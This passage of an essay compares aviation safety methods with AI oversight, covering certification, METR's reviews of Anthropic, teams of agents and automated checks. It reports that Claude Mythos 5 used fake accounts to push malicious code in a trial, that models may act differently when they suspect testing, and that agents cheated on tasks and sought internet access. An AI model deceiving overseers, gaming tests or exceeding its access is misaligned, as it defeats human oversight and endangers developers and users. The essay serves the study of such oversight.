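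A developer investigating itself may also settle on a convenient cause. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the letter in a critic's list of complaints, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. The Nagoya investigators listed twelve factors and did not have to choose between the lever and the crew. Similarly, a bad network setting and a model's disposition to exploit it can both be causes.

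The NTSB has a duty to supply reliable facts about aviation incidents, but the United States has no equivalent agency for AI. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### Approval before use

The FAA can keep an airliner out of service until its maker meets rules the maker did not write. No American regulator certifies AI models this way, so developers mostly approve their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that takes place before employees start using a new model. Reviewing a model this early makes sense because it can do harm inside the company that built it, even before release.

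But Anthropic also sets the standard. The critic Mowshowitz quotes complains that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Boeing, by contrast, could not have relaxed the one-in-a-billion limit for the 737 MAX, although its assumption about pilots determined whether that limit applied.

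It may be too early to copy certification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. Cotra, who works with METR, wants outside investigators to produce evidence first and publish as much of it as possible. Other developers could then copy what works, and other scientists could judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Aviation followed roughly this order, with Fitts and Jones collecting accounts of pilots' errors more than sixty years before the FAA had a rule on designing for such errors.

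### Training, licences and trials with real users

Airline pilots qualify on a particular type of aircraft and keep taking tests, but anyone can start using an AI agent without a test. Kahn and colleagues found the same gap in cars, where drivers get new driving software over the air with written notes but no exam. The notes for Tesla's 2023 safety update were optional and easy to ignore. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable. People who switch between AI models could easily make the same mistake.

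It would be reasonable to require a qualification for people who let agents change a hospital's or a bank's live systems, though licensing everyone who uses a chatbot would be absurd. The qualification could resemble a pilot's type rating, and it would have to include practice at catching wrong output. Patriot crews also took courses, but those taught them to react quickly rather than to doubt the computer.

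Testing with representative users shows whether the supervisor's job is possible. The European AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses, but requiring oversight does not make people able to provide it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to check borderline grades or answers where they expected the AI to be weak.

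That was a design workshop, so it produced no error rates, but it showed that a job was unworkable before anyone had to do it. Faas and colleagues also cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the need, control over one's own state, and the motivation to do the job properly. A programmer looking at the fiftieth permission request of the day certainly has the power to intervene, but often has little of the other three. Rule 25.1302 requires airliner makers to test this before release, but no general rule requires the same of companies that make coding agents.

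### Outside review

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was modest and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models in July, and that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring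 was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Someone has to keep repeating the review, because an argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve.

A separate METR team had much closer access. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, though Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used this power to remove most of the evidence METR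 found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR has still criticised Anthropic, writing in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Like METR, the NTSB cannot order design changes, and the FAA does not always adopt its recommendations. Unlike METR, however, the NTSB has a legal right to the evidence.

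According to Anthropic, other companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and Cotra warned in September that talk of auditing was premature.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have laid some groundwork by taking part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

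### Where the comparison strains

Aviation's methods depend on engineers knowing what the equipment is for. A task analysis for a fuel alert can list every decision the pilots must make, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. This weakens the case for certifying a model as a whole, though particular uses could still be approved.

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units of work. An AI system wrote the program that defined the part's shape, and the program had to pass 23 automatic checks. Established software calculated the stresses. Some stresses looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough, so the decision went to an engineer. This was a single case run by the paper's author, but it shows how one job can use AI freely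 in some places and not at all in others.

Aviation's reliance on trained users does not carry over to consumer AI products. Boeing could at least argue that pilots would respond correctly because airlines train them, but the developer of a consumer product has no similar argument. The product has to be safe whoever uses it, so trials with ordinary users are more pressing than they are in aviation.

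Frequent model updates weaken the evidence from testing. As with failure-free flying hours, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 1,000 attempts. An update can change the model's behaviour, so the count may have to start again. Ten updates a year would require 30,000 failure-free attempts if each one restarted the count, which is feasible for automated tests but not for most trials with people. Aircraft software changes less often, and a regulator can insist on seeing the changes first.

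The old lessons about over-reliance are more urgent when errors are plausible. A failed instrument may show a warning flag or an impossible reading, while a language model's wrong answers usually read just like its right ones. Sellen and Horvitz's proposal to display confidence would help only if the confidence is accurate in unusual cases, which are the hardest to check.

The most damaging difference is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In July 2026, during a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains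 the improvement. An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that developers are losing the ability to observe how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

If that is right, good behaviour in a trial doesn't show that a model will behave well in service, and certification depends on that inference. Pilots also fly more carefully with an examiner aboard, and airlines deal with this partly by analysing recordings of ordinary flights. The equivalent for AI is to monitor real use and report the findings, so this difference makes incident reporting and investigation more important. Developers should still run trials, because they learn something useful when a model misbehaves even though it suspects a test.

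### Teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly run several AI agents on one job, and as in a crew, it can be unclear who is responsible for noticing trouble. People in groups may do less when they think somebody else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Teams of agents might do the same, with each agent leaving the checking to the others. If so, naming one agent as safety lead could help.

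The Portland crash suggests that assigning someone to watch for a danger is only part of the remedy. The flight engineer, whose duties included monitoring the fuel, warned that it would run low. But the crew did not make the danger clear, and the captain did not act on what they said. A safety lead among AI agents would also need teammates that respond to its warnings. Adding a second checker may not help, since pairs of students in Skitka and Mosier's experiment missed as much as individuals did.

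If agents neglect checks in teams, the causes may differ from those in a cockpit. A first officer may keep quiet out of respect for rank or fear for their career, and assertiveness training addresses those motives. An agent has no career to protect, but it might ignore a problem because its instructions covered only part of the job, or because it imitates how people write to colleagues. In that case, a clear assignment might help, while practising polite challenges might have no effect.

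A second human pilot also brings different experience, whereas two agents may be copies of one model. Even different models tend to make the same mistakes. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, with larger and more accurate models making similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. An agent serving as safety lead may therefore check carefully and still miss what its teammates missed. It also can't be held accountable for the result as a captain can, so a named person must still be accountable.

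Above all, crew training assumes that everyone aboard wants to land safely. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe agents at OpenAI that debated, pressured one another and chose leaders while they coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain internet access, and better teamwork would have made that worse. AI developers do have one advantage over airlines, because they can run the same team thousands of times with and without a safety lead.

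### Should capable AI replace the human check?

Some evidence from aviation and AI weighs against having human checks at all. People tire, unlike software, and in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, an automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than the people did. Sellen and Horvitz accept that machines may be more accurate at prediction and diagnosis, and that people may reasonably skip detailed oversight when the stakes are low and the system's behaviour is well understood. They would still keep a person in charge, largely so that somebody is accountable. But they also cite a warning that people end up taking the blame for badly designed systems, and a reviewer who cannot find the errors is in that position.

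Replacing a person with a machine makes the most sense when the danger can be defined, tests have compared the machine's misses and false alarms with people's, the machine does not have the same blind spots as the system it checks, and a mistaken intervention does little harm. The table applies these conditions to one case from aviation and two from AI.

| Condition | Auto GCAS | Screening an agent's commands | Deciding whether a model is safe to release |
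|---|---|---|---|
| Definable danger | Yes, the ground | Partly, since deletion is easy to define and the user's intention is not | No settled definition |
| Compared with people | Yes, against the point at which pilots pull up | Misses yes, false alarms only in part | No |
| Separate blind spots | Yes, it uses a terrain map and does not depend on the pilot's senses | Doubtful if one AI model judges another | Doubtful if the developer's own model is the judge |
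| Cheap mistakes | Usually | Usually, since the user can overrule a block | A wrong approval may be very costly |

The evidence therefore favours screening routine commands automatically and having people handle those the software refers to them. Tan's distinction between a sound check and the right check still applies. Software can prove that a part matches its written specification, but somebody has to judge whether the specification describes what the engineers need.

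Release decisions meet none of the conditions yet. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may well catch mistakes that people overlooked. It cannot replace METR's review, because any flaw Claude shares with the models under assessment would also affect its conclusions.
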